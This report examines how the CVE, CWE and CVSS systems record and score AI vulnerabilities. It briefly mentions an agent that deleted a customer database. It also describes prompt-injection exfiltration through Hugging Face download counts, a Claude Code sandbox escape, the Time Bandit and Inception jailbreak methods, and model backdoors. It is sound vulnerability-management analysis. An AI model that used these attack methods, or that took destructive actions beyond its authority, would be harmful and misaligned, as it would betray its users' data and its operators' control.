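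Searching the descriptions for the words "prompt injection" works a little better. It finds Cursor and REMS but misses GitHub Copilot and EchoLeak.

Researchers have therefore tried sorting the whole catalogue. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, which he presented at the AISec workshop in October 2025, classified about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. He used a system of several AI agents on an "actor-critic" pattern, in which one agent proposes a label and another criticises it. Each CVE went into one of three categories:

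- Non-AI, for everything unrelated to AI.
- AI Supply Chain, for traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI products depend on. The SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM would belong here.
- Adversarial AI, for attacks on the AI itself. The system also sorted these by type, using a taxonomy that NIST published in 2025.

About 1.57% of the CVEs, or roughly 2,000, involved AI. Two thirds of these (1.05% of the total) were supply-chain flaws, and the other third (0.52%, or about 670 CVEs) were adversarial. Disclosures of adversarial flaws became more frequent from 2024.

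The split between the two AI categories is plausible, and it agrees with the CVE Program's AI Working Group, which told the Board that most problems arise in applications. The adversarial figure is less certain because the study's abstract gives no error rate for the classifier, and even a low rate could distort the count for such a small category. If the agents wrongly filed one ordinary CVE in 200 as adversarial, those mistakes would account for about 630 entries, nearly the whole category. Having a second agent check the first helps less if both make the same kind of mistake.

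Errors in the other direction are also likely, because CVE descriptions are short. An agent that read only Microsoft's sentence about "command injection" in GitHub Copilot could reasonably call it a traditional flaw. Maugeri acknowledges the problem and recommends adding the full text of advisories and the related weakness entries, and using more advanced models. He also found that some attack types in the NIST taxonomy hardly appear among CVEs, which could mean that they are rare or that nobody reports them as CVEs.

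Other sources count different things. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites a count of "AI-related" CVEs by the security company Trend Micro. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* counts by vendor, and Moia, Meneses and Sanz's *An Analysis of Real-World Vulnerabilities and Root Causes* counts by software library. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) leaves out what it considers secondary tools, such as WordPress plugins with AI features. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues' *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) examines the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a volunteer project outside the CVE system.

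| Source | What counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency Security | Flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations | 2024 | 4 |
| GCVE | CVEs with the prompt-injection weakness class | To 11 November 2026 | 29 |
| Krawczyk and colleagues | Vulnerability entries in AVID | 2022 and 2023 | 40 |
| Moia and colleagues | All CVEs in 93 libraries related to language models | 2019 to 2024 | 719 |
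| Expel | AI-related CVEs from 50 AI vendors | All those tracked at publication | More than 1,250 |
| Maugeri | CVEs that AI agents classed as AI-relevant | 2021 to 2025 | About 2,000 |
| Black Kite, citing Trend Micro | "AI-related" CVEs | 2025 | More than 2,100 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Trend Micro's figure is 4.42% of all CVEs published in 2025, almost three times Maugeri's share, but Maugeri's data go back to a time when few companies sold products built on language models. The definitions must also differ. Trend Micro counted about 1,600 AI-related CVEs in 2024, which brings its total for 2024 and 2025 to around 3,700, far more than Maugeri found in almost five years. For 2024 alone, Trend Micro's count is about 400 times Fluency Security's.

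Most of that gap comes from ordinary bugs. All four of Fluency Security's cases for 2024 involved prompt injection, whereas a count by library includes any mistake in the library's code, even one unrelated to a model. Moia and colleagues found at least one CVE in a little over 37% of their libraries, so about 35 libraries account for all 719. Adding or dropping one heavily studied library could change the total a lot.

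A count by vendor can miss other records. The GitHub Copilot record lists Microsoft as the vendor and Visual Studio 2022 as the product, so a count using a list of AI companies without Microsoft would miss it.

AVID has a broad rule for what it accepts, but this hasn't produced a large number of entries. It accepts problems that would never get a CVE ID, such as a model that judged the mood of a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on which country the sentence named. But it relies on volunteers to submit entries, and Krawczyk and colleagues found no entries from after 2023 in its vulnerability list.

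None of these totals measures how much danger AI products pose. Expel found evidence of exploitation for only 4.2% of the AI-related CVEs it tracks. Despite its uncertain accuracy, Maugeri's adversarial category is the better starting point for estimating how often attackers could manipulate a model, because the larger totals consist mostly of conventional bugs. A count by library or vendor is more useful to a company estimating how much patching its AI software will need.

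### The case against patching one product at a time

Critics of product-by-product records can cite how often the same attack recurs. In June 2024 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison described a leak in GitHub Copilot Chat as "the same vulnerability we see time and time again" and listed earlier examples in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM (Willison, 2024). Each chat application had access to private data, read text from strangers and could display images, so an attacker could send the data out in an image's address. GitHub responded by blocking images from untrusted domains. A year later, the EchoLeak attack extracted data from another Microsoft product through an image request to a trusted domain.

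On this view, a series of closed records misleads buyers, who see several unrelated bugs, all fixed, when the products share a flaw that nobody has fixed and that the next product will probably have too. CNAs' use of weakness classes adds to the problem, since a search for the class finds so few of the cases. Reports of AI incidents do not fill the gap either. *Position* (2024), a paper on vulnerability disclosure for AI, points out that the EU's AI Act requires these reports on the basis of harm and impact. A shared flaw that has not yet hurt anyone could therefore go unreported.

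Defenders of the present practice reply that the catalogue exists to tell people what to update. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) calls vulnerabilities in products the "main stock and trade" of vulnerability management. NVIDIA argues that the statistical behaviour of models is not a vulnerability under the CVE definition and that developers have to deal with it when they design an application. It compares the problem to SQL injection, where the fault is not in SQL.

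Prompt injection is only partly comparable to SQL injection. SQL gives developers a dependable way to keep data separate from commands, and a developer who doesn't use it has made a mistake. Language models have no equivalent, so a developer can't prevent a model from treating data as commands and can only limit what the model can do when that happens.

The reply's practical point is stronger, since a single record for prompt injection could not name a version to install. Still, only two of the four records name one. Microsoft had already repaired its hosted Copilot when it published the EchoLeak record, and the REMS record includes no fix. An organisation that reads those two records can still check whether its data leaked before Microsoft's repair, or restrict who may use the REMS chat assistant until OpsTree changes it.

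CNAs could address much of the objection while keeping product-level records. A CVE Record can list more than one weakness class, and VulDB assigned DeepSeek-Reasonix both the class for prompt injection and one for mixing untrusted data with trusted data. If Microsoft and GitHub did the same, a search would find the related cases, each with its own version numbers.

Linking records would also help. According to the CVE Program's notes from its July 2026 forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys said that CVE information should better capture how attackers combine vulnerabilities. The Cursor flaws can't be linked this way, because CVE-2025-54135 covers the missing approval and the "separate prompt injection vulnerability" in the advisory has no ID of its own.

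## Weakness classes, severity scores and the US database

Administrators often decide what to patch using a weakness class, a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products, which a CVE Record doesn't have to include. The CNA can supply these details, and the NVD, national CERTs and software vendors can add their own versions. All three kinds of detail are based on assumptions about ordinary software that don't always hold for AI products.

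A flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows where they fail. The agent retrieves web pages with a tool called WebFetch, and Anthropic had pre-approved the site huggingface.co, so the agent could visit it without asking the user. Anyone can publish AI models there, and the approval covered every page on the site, including an attacker's. According to MITRE's CVE Record *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an attacker who got hostile text into the agent's input could make it request files from the attacker's own repositories. Hugging Face counts such requests as downloads, so an attacker could use the counts to extract data. For example, the attacker could create a repository for each possible character at each position in a password. The agent would request files from the repositories that spell out the password, and the attacker would read it from the download counts. Anthropic fixed the flaw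 in version 2.1.163.

### The class for prompt injection

CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", applies to a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the user's input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and it appeared in the catalogue that November. According to GCVE, which keeps a copy of the entry, it also includes parts of two proposals that other contributors submitted in 2023.

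The catalogue lists prompt injection as a child of CWE-77, command injection, in which a program builds a command from outside input and fails to neutralise "special elements" that could change what the command does. For example, a quotation mark in a database query can end the data and begin a new instruction. A developer can list these characters and make them harmless. No such list exists for prompts, because any ordinary English sentence may work as an instruction. The term "improper neutralization" implies that proper neutralization is possible, but no known method fully separates instructions from data in a language model.

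The entry's two worked examples show how much the fix depends on the application. In one, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers, and an attacker adds a request for a pirate poem about parrots to the second number. The entry suggests rejecting any input that does not look like a CWE number. This works because the program needs only a few digits from the user, but a similar filter would not work for an email assistant, which has to accept ordinary sentences.

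The other example is a joke-telling agent that has a secret token in its system prompt and reveals it when a user asks. The improved code only tells the model to refuse. The entry describes this as a significant reduction in risk, which seems optimistic, because it also warns that developers can't confirm they have removed the behaviour without thorough testing and continuous monitoring. Its advice to keep secrets out of the prompt is better. The entry also rates input sanitisation as highly effective, although it notes that a model often has no way to recognise a malicious instruction.

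CWE-1427 covers only some of the flaws that most people would call prompt injection. Its guidance, which GCVE reproduces, tells analysts to check that the mistake lies in how the product builds the prompt. A different class may fit better if the product trusted third-party text that it should not have, as often happens when an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email. A different class may also fit jailbreaks better. Analysts who follow this guidance will leave CWE-1427 off many records of such flaws, which may partly explain why only 29 records carry it.

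The Claude Code record does not list that class either. GitHub, which assigned the ID, chose three others: a list of allowed inputs that is too permissive, exposure of sensitive information, and a covert storage channel. The first describes the mistake, the second the harm and the third the method. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) uses a fourth class, CWE-863, for incorrect authorisation. Each choice is reasonable, but someone searching for similar flaws would have to guess which aspect the analyst had classified.

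### Other AI classes and CWE 5.0

In April 2026 the catalogue's editors grouped the weaknesses that matter for AI in a list, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. It contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in the catalogue, and only four are specific to AI. The other 13 are familiar mistakes, such as weaknesses related to SQL injection, missing authorisation checks and the unsafe unpacking of data that caused the React bug. One of these, running with unnecessary privileges, now has the alternative name "Excessive Agency", a term for agents that can do more than their task requires.

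Besides CWE-1427, the AI-specific classes are:

- CWE-1039, for recognition systems that mishandle inputs altered to fool them, such as a doctored image.
- CWE-1426, for products that do not properly check what a generative model produces.
- CWE-1434, for settings that make a model produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs. The CWE Program (2025) announced this one in September 2025.

CWE-1426 is often the most useful of the four for a developer. It applies when a product doesn't adequately check a generative model's output, which nobody can directly control, against the product's security, content or privacy policy. It would suit EchoLeak, in which a safeguard missed the link in Copilot's answer. CWE-1434 is harder to apply because it depends on an "unacceptably high rate" of errors, which its definition doesn't quantify.

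The editors acknowledge in a note in the list that it is still hard to tell common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. They add that the line between instructions and data may matter less to CWE than AI researchers think, because the catalogue describes insecure behaviour whatever its cause. This is a fair argument for having the class, but it is less helpful to someone who must choose a class for a flaw. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* advises such people to consider first whether the flaw is a general software weakness that happens to occur in an AI product.

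CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, changed the catalogue's structure more than its account of prompt injection. The catalogue now contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0*. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes a new format that lets editors assign AI-specific development stages to a weakness. Older entries could refer only to stages such as design and implementation, which suit a program better than a trained model. CWE-1427 now lists training as a stage at which the weakness can arise.

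The format also has a new way to mark two classes as overlapping, which would help with flaws like the one in Claude Code. The editors have not used it for CWE-1427, whose only listed relationship is with its parent. According to the entry's history, version 5.0 added examples but did not change the definition.

### How CVSS produces a number

CVSS version 3.1 calculates its score from the answers to eight fixed questions about the flaw itself, called the base metrics. These questions do not cover whether attackers are using the flaw or how important the affected machine is.

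| Metric | Question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker be? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Must another person take part? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
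| Scope | Does the harm reach beyond the vulnerable component's own security authority? | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | How badly does each suffer? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

When the scope is unchanged, the calculation has three steps:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction
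- Base score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope changes, a different impact formula applies, low and high privileges have slightly larger weights, and the sum is multiplied by 1.08. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and those above 8.9 are critical.

Version 4.0 replaces this arithmetic with a table of scores that experts derived by comparing groups of flaws. It also splits some of the questions. "Attack requirements" now covers conditions that must already exist at the target, and user interaction can be either passive, such as opening a page, or active.

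### One flaw, three scores

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists two scores for the Claude Code flaw: GitHub's 6.0 (medium) under CVSS version 4.0 and the NVD's 9.1 (critical) under version 3. Red Hat, which ships Claude Code inside one of its products, gives a preliminary 5.3 under version 3.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists the company's answers beside the NVD's.

| | NVD, version 3.1 | Red Hat, version 3.1 | GitHub, version 4.0 |
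|---|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | Low | High | Low, with attack requirements present |
| User interaction | None | Required | Passive |
| Confidentiality | High | High | High |
| Integrity | High | None | None |
| Score | 9.1 | 5.3 | 6.0 |

The NVD's answers give an impact of 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44), or 5.18, and an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. Their sum rounds up to 9.1. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), from Croatia's national CERT, lists these components as 5.2 and 3.9. Red Hat's answers lower impact to 3.60, exploitability to 1.62 and the score to 5.3.

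The gap between 6.0 and 9.1 comes from the NVD's judgement of the flaw rather than the change of version. GitHub's answers, translated as closely as possible into version 3.1, are the same as Red Hat's and would also give 5.3.

The largest difference is in the integrity rating. Changing only that rating from high to none lowers the NVD's score from 9.1 to 7.5. The published description covers only reading data and sending it out, and mentions no way to alter anything, so the NVD's high rating is hard to defend.

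User interaction is harder to score, and here the difficulty does come from AI. The metric is meant for cases where a person opens a file or clicks a link, but an agent can find and read the hostile page by itself after its user has asked for something harmless. If a developer starts the session and sends the agent to an unfamiliar project, "required" seems right. If the agent runs every night on a schedule, "none" is better because nobody takes part. The same flaw in the same version of the program could therefore be scored either way. With integrity already at none, requiring interaction lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.5.

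### Attacks that work some of the time

Complexity accounts for the remaining drop, from 6.5 to 5.3. Under CVSS 3.1, an attack has low complexity if the attacker can expect to repeat it successfully, and high complexity if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The same injected instruction may work on one attempt and fail on the next. CVSS has no metric for the probability of success, so a technique that works one time in two and one that works one time in fifty could both be rated "high" complexity.

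A sensible way to choose between low and high complexity is to consider how easily the attacker can try again. If each attempt at an injection has a one in ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Complexity should therefore be rated low if the attacker can send the emails for free and without being noticed, and high if the attacker gets only one chance or if each failure shows the user a strange message. The attempts may be less independent than this calculation assumes, since a model that resists a certain wording once may resist it nearly every time.

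In the Claude Code flaw, hostile text might fail to get the model to make the request, but once the model made it, the program approved it every time. GitHub's version 4.0 answers express this quite well, with low complexity for the faulty approval and a separate requirement that the attacker can get untrusted content into the session. Version 3.1 covers both facts with a single answer.

Base scores are supposed to describe what stays constant about a flaw over time, but retraining a model can change how often an attack works even if the faulty code stays the same. The CWE-1427 entry advises developers to run each test several times and to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. CNAs would make their scores easier to check if they did the same and stated the model, the number of attempts and the number of successes in the description.

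### From 7.7 to 10.0

The severity score of another Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-25725, rose further. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, which is meant to isolate them from the rest of the computer. Before version 2.1.2, the sandbox did not protect one settings file if the file was missing when the program started. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add commands that ran with the computer's normal privileges the next time Claude Code started.

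Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code < 2.1.2 透過 settings.json 插入造成沙箱逸出 (CVE-2026-25725)* (2026), a Chinese-language page about a scanner check for this flaw, lists scores of 10.0 under version 3 and 7.7 under version 4.0. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) includes a copy of the CVE Record with the same 7.7 and the same vector, the string of answers behind a score. The record has no version 3 score, so the 10.0 did not come from GitHub. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25725* also shows 10.0.

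Again, the answers differ more than the scoring versions do. In the version 3 vector, the attack is simple, nobody else has to take part and the harm spreads to another component. In GitHub's answers, certain conditions must exist, a user takes part passively and no other system is harmed. Translated into version 3.1, GitHub's answers would produce a score of 7.5, close to the 7.7.

Neither set of answers is entirely convincing. Somebody normally has to restart Claude Code before the planted commands run, so "no interaction" overstates how easy the attack is. But code that breaks out of a sandbox and gains the computer's privileges has plainly crossed a boundary, and GitHub's answers do not show that. With interaction required and the scope changed, version 3.1 gives a score of 9.6 if the missing file counts as an ordinary situation and 8.3 if it counts as a special condition. That choice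 would change the deadline for a company that patches critical flaws within days and high-severity ones within weeks.

### What the NVD still adds

NVD analysts used to add a weakness class, a severity score and a product list to records that lacked them. They now do this only for exploited flaws, software used by the federal government and critical software. They scored the flaw in Claude Code's web tool within six days. A prompt-injection flaw in a start-up's chat assistant will often meet none of these conditions, in which case its record stays as the CNA wrote it.

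How much this matters depends on the CNA. VulnCheck's record for REMS, the monitoring product that revealed its system prompt, included a weakness class and CVSS scores of 4.3 under version 3.1 and 5.3 under version 4.0. MITRE's CNA of last resort tends to omit these details. A company that patches in order of score may never get to a record that has no score.

Gaps in product naming are more common. GitHub's record for the web-tool flaw names the maker and the product but omits the standard product identifier that many scanners match against. INCIBE's page includes it. OpenCVE lists the sandbox flaw under both "Anthropic" and "Anthropics". Even a complete NVD entry can omit copies of the software bundled with other products. According to Red Hat's page, its OpenShift Dev Spaces includes version 2.1.138 of Claude Code, so an administrator who never installed the agent may still have the vulnerable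 version.

Losing the NVD's product list matters little for a service that runs only on its maker's servers, because customers have no version to look up. Missing enrichment can even help, since nobody would have seen the doubtful 9.1 for the web-tool flaw without the NVD's analysts. But readers would also have had no second opinion if GitHub's score had been the wrong one.

CISA fills part of the gap by judging whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or has published a working example, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. For the web-tool flaw, it answered "none", "no" and "partial" 31 minutes after GitHub published the record. These answers avoid the false precision of a decimal score and suit AI flaws rather better, but a scanner can't use them to determine which products to flag.

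NIST asked the public in August 2026 how it should modernise the NVD. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied for the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. They proposed four structural changes to the whole CVE ecosystem, on the premise that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities. Changing the wider system makes sense because the NVD's analysts can only work with what CNAs send them, and more analysts would still receive records that omit the model or the affected version.

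### Fifty-four flaws that did not exist

A weakness class and a severity score can make a record look as though somebody has tested the flaw. In August 2026 the software security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the invented CVEs had still reached the NVD, and that one had the maximum severity score of 10.

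The normal process does not require anyone to reproduce a flaw. If the public material behind a record is convincing but made up, an NVD analyst can follow every step correctly and still produce a detailed entry for a flaw that does not exist. The volume of records also leaves little time to question them. GCVE counts 8,311 records from VulnCheck in 180 days, about 46 a day, and 3,859 from VulDB.

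The finding shows that a batch of invented flaws can get published, but it does not mean that most CVEs are false. All 55 came from one source, and they make up less than 0.1% of the entries published by mid-September. The people who run the system are familiar with the problem. In the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), participants complained of hallucinated, duplicate and low-quality reports, but also credited AI with faster and better drafting.

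Constantin says AI coding agents are the ones likely to be misled by false records. A programmer may notice that a record describes a function the software doesn't have, but an agent told to fix every listed flaw might rewrite sound code in response.

Stricter checking would catch many invented reports about ordinary software, because an analyst can test the supposed exploit on the named version. Genuine reports about language models would be harder to verify. An injection that succeeded twice in forty attempts may fail when an analyst tries it five times, and the maker of a hosted model may have replaced it since the report. The analyst can hardly tell an honest report from a hallucinated one unless the finder has kept the prompts, the outputs and the date of each attempt.

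## Jailbreaks, false answers and poisoned models

Most prompt-injection records describe a missing check in the software around a model. In other cases there is no such check to describe because the harm is in the model's output, such as instructions for making a weapon, a stranger's medical details, or the name of a software package that does not exist. People disagree about whether the model itself has a vulnerability in these cases, and much of the disagreement is about what a CVE ID is for.

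### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that a CVE ID almost never belongs to a model. In its view, a model is a file of numbers that a program loads, so the vulnerabilities are in the program. It sorts the CVEs that people propose for models into three categories:

- Flaws in an application or framework, such as careless handling of user sessions or unsafe loading of a model file. These can get CVE IDs, but for the application or framework.
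- Supply chain problems, such as tampered weights, poisoned datasets and compromised repositories. NVIDIA would track these with supply chain security measures, such as checks on where a file came from.
- Statistical behaviours of models, such as memorising training data, bias, and being fooled by specially altered inputs. NVIDIA leaves these to application developers.

NVIDIA proposes two questions for doubtful cases. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function, turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an ID would help users find and fix it, rather than only restate an attack that works on every model. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no.

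NVIDIA compares model theft to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker who can't read a website's database directly slips questions into its queries and works out the contents one bit at a time. The database answers each query correctly, and the fault is in the website, which let the attacker's text into the query. Similarly, an attacker can copy a model by sending it enough queries, but NVIDIA places the fault in the application, which allowed unlimited queries or returned more detail than users needed.

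NVIDIA allows one exception, for deliberately poisoned weights. An attacker who adds malicious samples to the training data can plant a backdoor that makes, for example, an image classifier mislabel any picture containing a hidden trigger. The result is a specific file with a reproducible fault, and NVIDIA accepts that this "may warrant CVE-level tracking", though it often prefers supply chain checks even for poisoned weights.

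The argument is strongest on usefulness, because an administrator gains nothing from a record stating that a model, like all others, can be tricked. It is weaker on the definition of a vulnerability. NVIDIA describes a CVE vulnerability as a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, but leaves out the CVE definition's words about an explicit or implicit security policy. The point that a model works "as designed" doesn't settle much either, since the CVE rules on insecure defaults apply to products that work exactly as designed.

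### The case for giving a model's flaw a name

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, published in 2020, before ChatGPT's release, states the opposing case well. Two of its four writers worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a part of Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws and is itself a CNA. The other two worked elsewhere in the university's Software Engineering Institute. The paper works through what would happen if models got CVE IDs. It describes a trained model as "fairly clearly a product" because it has a version and can stay in use for years.

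Their example was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two programs that detect people in images. Ready-trained versions of both were available for download, one since 2016. A company using either version to watch a door would want to know about the T-shirt and could respond, for example by making staff wear uniforms or switching to infrared cameras, which a printed pattern is much less likely to fool.

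This is a fair reply to NVIDIA's second question. Many models can be fooled by some pattern, but an ID could refer to this particular pattern and these particular files. The four researchers compare this to two web browsers that each have a buffer overflow, a common memory error. Each browser gets its own CVE ID even though the type of error is the same.

The database analogy also has an exception. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, agree that SQL injection is not normally a flaw in the database, but they say it is one when the query violates the database's permissions scheme. A maker's safety promise can serve as such a scheme. Suppose a hospital buys a model because its maker promises that nobody can extract patient records from it. If somebody does, the maker has broken a security policy, and it matters little to the patients whether the protection was supposed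 to be in the code or the weights.

A security policy for a model may have to allow some errors. The four researchers suggest defining the policy as an acceptable error rate, which an attacker violates by feeding the system inputs that would otherwise be rare. They concede that security analysts find such policies hard to reason about.

An ID also has practical value. The NVD takes only flaws that have one, and the researchers note that when US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually understand "known" to mean "in the NVD". Scientists can publish papers about a flaw for years without the people who run the affected systems hearing of it.

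The same researchers acknowledged that every released model would have had an open CVE ID and no fix, because as of 2020 an attacker who knew a model's defences could defeat any trained model. Many organisations require staff to fix known vulnerabilities promptly, so they would have been permanently breaking their own rules. The researchers also tried using CVSS to score a general flaw in how classifiers learn. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, and the same algorithm might help steer a car, so they arrived at 10.0 but doubted that this was sensible.

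CERT/CC had published a note on that general flaw without a CVE ID. The researchers read the rules of the time as calling for one, but several CERT/CC analysts thought the flaw would fit better as a weakness class. That objection is weaker when an ID covers one version of one model, because users may be able to install a replacement.

### Five behaviours

**Jailbreaks.** NVIDIA blames the application for failing to detect or limit hostile prompts. That description fits poorly when a chatbot's maker has trained refusals into the weights, because the model is then one of the main defences. But NVIDIA's second question still weighs against assigning an ID, since jailbreaks are a problem for language models generally. The case for an ID needs a promise specific enough to be broken, such as a list of requests that a certain version will always refuse. Even then, customers of a hosted chatbot would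 have no fix to install. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can often train the refusals away, and so has little need of a jailbreak.

**Memorised training data.** The case for an ID is much stronger when a model can reproduce a private record from its training data, because this is a loss of confidentiality in the ordinary sense. NVIDIA replies that the model is behaving as expected and that the remedy belongs in the wider system. But one remedy it names, differential privacy, limits how much any single record can influence the trained model. This changes the weights, so it is hard to argue that the fault lies entirely outside them. Different models also memorise different records, so people who had downloaded version 2 could learn from an ID that they should delete it and use version 3.

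Reproducing training data would count as a vulnerability only if the data were private. In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, with evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles word for word. The newspaper had already published them, so that dispute is about copyright.

A coding assistant sometimes hallucinates a software package and recommends it to a developer. An attacker who notices the invented name can publish malicious code under it, and developers who follow the advice will then install that code. The false answer does no damage until someone claims the name, and another model may invent the same one. The malicious package does not qualify for a CVE ID either, because the CVE rules exclude general-purpose malicious code.

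If an agent installs packages without checking them or asking, a CNA can record the missing check as a flaw in the agent. If an assistant only suggests a package and a person installs it, a CVE ID seems wrong, as it does for most false answers. Cattell and Ghosh point out that people expect models to make mistakes, so a report that a spam filter misfiled one email is of little use, but an easy, repeatable way past the filter is worth reporting.

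**Destructive acts by agents.** Both sides can agree on how to classify the case of the agent that deleted a customer database, since the record would describe a missing confirmation step. A model version that deletes things far more often than its predecessor would be harder to classify. Users would want a warning, but the evidence would be a deletion rate measured over many runs, and the maker might dispute how it was measured.

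**Planted backdoors** are the clearest candidates for a CVE ID because they involve a particular file, a trigger that others can test, and an obvious remedy, which is to stop using the file. Supply chain checks only help before a download, whereas a CVE ID might alert a company that installed the model last year. If the maker planted the backdoor, checking the file's origin would only confirm that it came from the maker. Backdoors are hard to prove, however, because the trigger could be a phrase that nobody thinks to try. Other people may also have retrained the model and released it under new names, so a useful record would need the trigger and some way to recognise the copies.

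### Classifiers with and without CVE IDs

CNAs have not kept strictly to NVIDIA's position. CVE-2019-8760 concerns Face ID, the feature that unlocks an iPhone when it recognises its owner's face. Apple fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models", according to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, but has not explained exactly what it changed in the models. Face ID decides who can unlock a phone, so there is clearly a security policy for the flaw to violate.

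CVE-2019-20634 is better documented. Proofpoint's spam filter scores incoming email, and it wrote details of the scores into the messages' technical headers. An attacker could send mail to nonexistent addresses and, on some systems, get back bounce messages with the scores attached. With enough scores, the attacker could train a copy of Proofpoint's classifier, study the copy, and write emails that the real filter would rate favourably.

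MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, published in March 2020, has a low severity score of 3.7. The score reflects a small loss of confidentiality, presumably what the attacker learns about the classifier, but not the spam that gets through. The record lists the affected product and version only as "n/a". NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) classifies the flaw as "Incorrect Comparison", a poor fit for a filter that revealed too much information to outsiders.

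Proofpoint agreed with the base score and said the flaw affected all versions of the product, but it disputed the practical danger. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company said it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that the vast majority of customers also used a newer engine, which adjusts its scoring for each recipient in real time. It advised customers to reject mail to invalid addresses, which prevents the bounce messages, and said they could also switch off the headers, though neither step changes the classifier.

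Cattell and Ghosh call this the first CVE issued for a problem caused by a machine learning model. The case can still fit NVIDIA's position, because the product is an email filter and the flaw was that it returned overly detailed output.

A flaw in Cylance's antivirus product the year before was more clearly a flaw in a model, but CERT/CC did not give it a CVE ID. The product used a neural network to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. The security firm Skylight Cyber found that adding certain strings of text to a malicious file usually made the network accept it. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. Cylance strengthened the model, removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and sent customers a patch automatically.

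CERT/CC listed "None" under CVE IDs for the Cylance antivirus flaw, although the flaw had most of what an administrator wants from a CVE Record: a named product, a patch and a date by which customers should have received it. CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) called the flaw a vulnerability and directed users to the patch. Russia's state vulnerability database added an entry for it in October 2019, and Vulners (2019) keeps a copy. Today rule 4.1.6 on imperfect defences would count against assigning an ID, but the CVE Program had no such rule in 2019.

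### Time Bandit and Inception

In 2025 CERT/CC used its own numbering system for jailbreaks. Dave Kuszmar had found that ChatGPT would discuss forbidden subjects if he set the conversation in a historical period and then moved gradually towards them. SC Media reported that he turned to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI had referred him to the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd, where its programme excluded problems in the model's own behaviour.

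CERT/CC notified OpenAI of a technique named "Time Bandit" on 16 December 2024 and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) 45 days later. It called the technique a "jailbreak vulnerability". CERT/CC staff reproduced it several times. ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating the usage policies but still answered it. The technique worked better with dates in the 1800s or 1900s. OpenAI said it was constantly working to make its models more robust against "exploits, including jailbreaks". CERT/CC reported that the company had mitigated the problem. A machine-readable version released by CERT/CC in July 2026 includes the centre's own number, VU#733789, but no CVE ID.

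The second note, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), appeared that April. In the "Inception" jailbreak, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scene and then a second scene inside it, where the safety rules do not apply. CERT/CC listed eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. In the other jailbreak, the user asks how the model should *not* answer a request and then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions. CERT/CC rated both low in severity on their own but was concerned that almost the same wording worked on so many products. The machine-readable version of the note lists no CVE IDs.

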